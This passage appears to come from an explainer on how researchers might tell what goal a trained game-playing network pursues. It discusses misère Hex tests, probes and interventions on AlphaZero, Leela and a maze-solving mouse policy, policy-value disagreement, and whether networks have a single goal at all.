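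The tester could train two more networks on both forms of Hex for comparison, one with a reward for winning and the other with a reward for completing a chain, whatever the input. A third would be untrained. The first two have known rewards that conflict in training, so the tester can check that these positions separate the two kinds of agent before using them on the network in question.

The network's forecasts provide a further check, because they can show whether it applied the misère input to Hex at all.

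| Move when the input shows misère | Forecast when the agent is about to complete a chain | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoids the chain | A loss | It pursues winning under the stated rule |
| Completes the chain | A loss | It pursues chains although it forecasts the result correctly |
| Completes the chain | A win | It did not apply the input to Hex, so its goal remains unknown |
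| Avoids the chain | A win | Its moves respond to the input but its forecasts do not |

The second row would be the most striking result, because neither ignorance of the rule nor a lack of skill would easily explain it. It would still need repeating with several separately trained networks, since the moves and the forecasts come from different outputs, and one might have adapted better than the other. The two can disagree, as they did when the CoinRun agent ran past the place its value network rated most highly.

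If the network avoided the chain, the result would be hard to interpret. Training on the other games rewarded the network for responding to the misère input, and may have taught it to pursue winning in general. A network trained on Hex alone might have learned to pursue chains. The programmer could investigate this by repeating the experiment with fewer and fewer other games. If the network avoided chains after training on twenty other games but not after training on two, the variety was probably responsible, either for the network's goal or for its ability to use the input. With no other games, the input would mean nothing to the network, and the test could not distinguish a goal of winning from a goal of building chains. The same problem applies to AlphaZero, which was trained on a single game with a single rule.

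## Looking inside the networks for a goal

Two networks can choose the same moves but compute them differently, so examining a network's internal activity might reveal things that its play does not. Researchers have two main tools for this, probes and interventions. A *probe* is a simple classifier or formula used to predict some feature of the situation from the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that feature. An *intervention* changes some of the activations to test whether the network's moves change, which can show that the network uses that information.

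### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed a network trained by AlphaZero's method. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Some concepts came from Stockfish's evaluation code, such as king safety and mobility, and they wrote 116 more, such as whether a file is contested. For each concept, they looked for a weighted sum of one layer's 16,384 activations that predicted its value in up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. They then scored the probe on new positions:

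r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c is the concept's true value in a position, g is the probe's prediction, and c̄ is the average of c over all positions. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

After 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation scored above 0.75 from the tenth of the twenty layers onwards. Another probe detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and its accuracy rose from layer to layer. The network therefore computes at least one move ahead before any tree search.

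McGrath and colleagues also did the reverse, predicting the network's forecast of the result from the concepts. Material began to matter after about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility after about 32,000. Material helps to predict who wins, so even a network that only forecasts results would give weight to it. This sequence therefore doesn't show that the agent first wanted material and later wanted something better.

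A researcher normally has to think of a concept before probing for it. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a method that searches AlphaZero's activations for concepts nobody has named and keeps those that another AI system can learn. Such a search might find an unsuspected statistical proxy, but it would have more trouble with a rule-bound one. As McGrath and colleagues warn, a probe can't distinguish a concept from something else that always accompanies it. "White can force a win" and "White can force checkmate" are true in exactly the same chess positions, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other.

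### What the Capture the Flag agents keep track of

Jaderberg and colleagues probed their agents with 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent has the flag. They asked each question about several points in the past, present and future, which gave 200 features, and trained the probes on 4.5 million game situations. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91% on the full agent and 70% on the version trained by self-play. The score is the chance that a probe rates a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 50%.

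Some features even had a dedicated neuron, such as one that was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. That information was spread over many neurons after 45,000 training games and concentrated in one by about 200,000.

An agent needs information about where the flags are whether its goal is to win matches or to collect rewards for captures, so these findings do not favour either goal. It would be more useful to look for a record of whether the agent's team is ahead with little time left. The thirteen internal rewards do not depend on the score, so an agent that pursues only those rewards has little use for this information. If changing the network's record of the score made the agent defend a late lead, that would be evidence that it pursues the match result. Finding the record without such an effect would prove little, because networks can hold information that they don't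 use.

### Why a constant goal resists probing

The score of a match changes, but the agent's goal may never have changed during training, which makes the goal a bad subject for a probe. McGrath and colleagues gave each yes-or-no probe equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Suppose c is 1 when the network is trying to win and 0 when it is trying to do something else. If AlphaZero always tries to win, every position is a positive example and there are no negative ones. Every c then equals the average, so the denominator of r² is zero and r² is undefined. The probe could also be right every time by ignoring the activations and always answering 1, and this would work equally well on a network with random weights.

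A researcher could get both kinds of example by training many networks, half of them with a different reward, and could then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. This could work for a statistical proxy, such as the margin of victory in Go. It can't work for a rule-bound proxy, because nothing inside the networks would depend on which group they belong to, as with the two stone-game networks described earlier.

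The training run that McGrath and colleagues studied included a small amount of variation. In 80% of its self-play games, a side resigned when its expected score fell to 5% or less, so many wins never reached checkmate. A network that predicted only delivered checkmates would have been wrong about those games. But the goal of reaching a position where checkmate can be forced would still have fitted nearly all of them.

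A goal that never changes also doesn't need to be stored as a separate quantity. Activations have to keep track of what differs between positions, such as where the kings are, while anything that stays the same can be built into the weights. Imagine a network whose last step is

forecast = 0.9 × (my mating chances) − 0.9 × (my opponent's mating chances)

Probes could find each side's chance of giving checkmate, but no third number represents the preference for giving it. That preference consists of the plus sign on the player's own chance and the minus sign on the opponent's, which are fixed once training ends.

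If a researcher swaps those signs, a program that always picks the move with the highest forecast will start trying to lose. But it will do this by getting itself checkmated, so the experiment still can't show whether it had been pursuing wins or checkmates before the swap.

### Look-ahead in Leela's network

Researchers studying networks' internals have had more success finding out how a network chooses its moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela's network without its tree search, on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

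To test this, Jenner and colleagues changed the board slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the network preferred a different move. They ran the network on the changed board, then copied its activations for a single square into a run on the original board. In the tenth layer, copying the square where the player's second move would land lowered the odds of the right first move, on average by enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Copying the most influential square with no obvious role in each puzzle would reduce a 50% probability only to about 37%.

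They also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square, through one number out of about 1.5 million of the same kind in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero lowered the probability of the right move by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe identified the player's following move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

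Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and reports that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and considers alternative lines. The extent of this look-ahead varies a lot with the position. Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

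These results are good evidence that some networks choose moves partly for their consequences, at least in the hard tactical puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected. An agent that does this is better described as pursuing a goal than one that only matches patterns. But the consequence that matters in the knight puzzle is checkmate, which is also a win, so the puzzle can't show which of the two the network is pursuing. Sokoban has the same ambiguity, because putting every box on a marked square completes the level.

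### Redirecting a mouse in a maze

The clearest interventions were made on one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained to guide a mouse through a maze to cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a layer about halfway through this network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In eleven of the channels, the high activations moved with the cheese.

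Mini and colleagues replaced those eleven channels with the same channels from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse mainly, but not entirely, through the cheese's position.

Mini and colleagues then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more effectively than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that they did not find.

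Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representations of a goal. They could find them because the cheese's location varied between mazes, which gave them the varied examples that a fixed win condition does not provide. But the edit only makes the mouse act as if the cheese were somewhere else, and doesn't make it seek something other than cheese. Whatever turns "the cheese is there" into "go there" was the same in every maze, and it could be built into the later weights like the plus and minus signs in the chess example.

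The same method could find a win condition that varies. If a network has trained on both ordinary and misère Hex, a researcher could copy activations from a misère game into an ordinary one and see whether the network starts to avoid completing a chain. AlphaZero's network has no such activations to copy because it trained with only one win condition.

### When the policy and the forecast disagree

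AlphaZero's training does not directly require the network's policy output (its move probabilities) to agree with its value output (its forecast of the game's result). If the two favour different moves, it is unclear which one a search for the network's goal should examine.

In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues looked for disagreements between policy and value outputs in small games with known solutions. They trained AlphaZero-style programs to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, then checked the value forecasts in every legal position. In some positions, the policy picked a winning move while the value output confidently predicted a loss. Most of the bad forecasts were in positions the program had rarely or never reached in training, so they didn't affect its results.

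For larger games, they made the program play the move it considered worst, to push it into unfamiliar positions. In 100,000 such games of each kind, they collected late positions with badly wrong forecasts, about 10,000 in tic-tac-toe on a 4 × 4 board and 53,000 in Connect Four. To measure disagreement, they turned the forecasts for each possible move into a second set of move probabilities, π_v, and compared it with the program's own, π_p:

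D = Σ π_p(a) log[π_p(a) / π_v(a)]

The average was 1.41 on the 4 × 4 board and 0.975 in Connect Four. These numbers are hard to interpret, partly because Grupen and colleagues had selected the positions for their bad forecasts. D also doesn't separate forecasts that contradict the policy from forecasts that rate all moves equally. If a position has one winning move and three losing ones, and the policy is certain of the winning move, D is 0.34 even when the forecasts are perfect (+1 for the winning move and −1 for the others), because their formula can't turn forecasts between −1 and +1 into very uneven probabilities. If the forecasts are the same for all four moves, D is 1.39. The forecasts are certain to favour another move only if D is higher than that. The individual examples from tic-tac-toe are therefore better evidence of contradiction than the averages.

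In Leela's network, the forecast is often right when the policy is wrong. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each layer into the network's policy output to see which move it would output if it stopped at that layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the right move and the final output did not. Nearly half of these solutions ended in checkmate. In 87% of the puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced it with a quiet move.

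The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found still worked in these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the network's failures to a learned preference for safe play in its last layers. When they altered the activations to counteract this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This is causal evidence for something very like a statistical proxy, since safe play usually helps a player win but sometimes means passing up a winning sacrifice. The result cannot help distinguish a goal of winning from a goal of checkmate, because rejecting a forced mate works against both.

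In 97% of these puzzles, the value output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. It gave those ratings when it was shown the later positions, and judging a position after a sacrifice is easier than foreseeing it. The policy had no access to the ratings when it chose, so the 97% figure does not show that the network identified the better move and then played another. Leela's tree search does have access to them, and Sandmann and colleagues report that the training target the search provides would put almost all its weight on the right move. The full program should therefore usually find the sacrifice that its policy does not choose.

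In tic-tac-toe, the policy can be closer to the goal of winning than the forecast is, while the opposite holds in Leela's puzzles. In CoinRun, the agent ran past the place that its value network rated most highly. If a goal is whatever correctly predicts an agent's choices, the policy's preferences determine the goal when the network plays alone. With search, the forecasts matter more, as do the rules that score finished games. The same network can therefore favor safe moves in one program and hardly favor them in the other.

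### Is there a single goal to find?

All of this assumes that a trained network has some terminal goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward is mainly a signal that changes a network during training by strengthening whatever computations led to it. There is no reason to expect this process to produce an agent that wants reward, and the agent may not want any one thing. Its policy could be a collection of habits, each triggered by certain situations. One habit might be to attack an exposed king, another to trade pieces when ahead, and another to give checkmate when it is available. Training would have strengthened each habit because it led to wins, without any part of the network representing winning.

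Animals are a useful comparison. They eat, rest and flee from predators, all of which helped their ancestors reproduce. But an animal that learned it could clone itself would probably feel no urge to do so, because it wants food and safety, not to spread its genes.

Defenders of a unified goal reply that habits can't explain skill in unfamiliar situations. An agent that has trained on thousands of games and then wins at a new one can't have memorized what to aim for in that game. They argue that it must have worked this out from something more general, which acts as its goal. They add that a capable search has to rank the outcomes it finds, and that if it ranked them inconsistently, it would keep undoing its own plans.

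The critics reply to the argument from new games that success in games resembling the old ones fits both views. If the new game has armed players in red and blue, the agent may shoot at the other colour because that worked in similar games. If the way to win is to stand still for thirty seconds, the agent will have to discover this by trial and error, whatever its goals are. The argument about ranking is stronger, but it applies only to agents that search, and only as far as their moves depend on the search.

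The two views do make different predictions.

| Situation | One goal governs the agent's choices | The agent has a collection of habits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A useful tendency, such as caution, would cost the game, and the network has found the win | It drops the tendency | The tendency often prevails |
| An irrelevant feature of the scene changes | Its choice stays the same | Its choice may change |
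| The win condition changes, and the agent understands the change | It adjusts its play in all parts of the game | It adjusts in some parts and keeps old habits in others |

Leela's overridden solutions in the first row and the maze results in the second both fit the habits view. Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese in 5,000 mazes. They were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. That alone doesn't rule out a single goal, since distance would also influence an agent that valued both the cheese and the corner and disliked long walks. But the straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it. The mouse can't walk through walls, so a good planner would consider only the steps, whereas the mouse seems to respond to cheese that looks close.

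Other evidence favours a more unified goal. Brown and Young's maze agents, for instance, mostly chose as if they ranked objects on a single scale. But these agents and the mouse are small networks without search, so they may reveal little about stronger ones.

AlphaZero combines both possibilities. Its programmers wrote its search to rank every outcome on one scale, but its network could still be a collection of habits that supplies the search with suggested moves and predicted results. In that case, there may be no answer to whether the network's goal is to win or to give checkmate, because training never required it to have one goal rather than the other. The third row of the table describes the most directly relevant test, but that test can't be run on a network trained under a single win condition.
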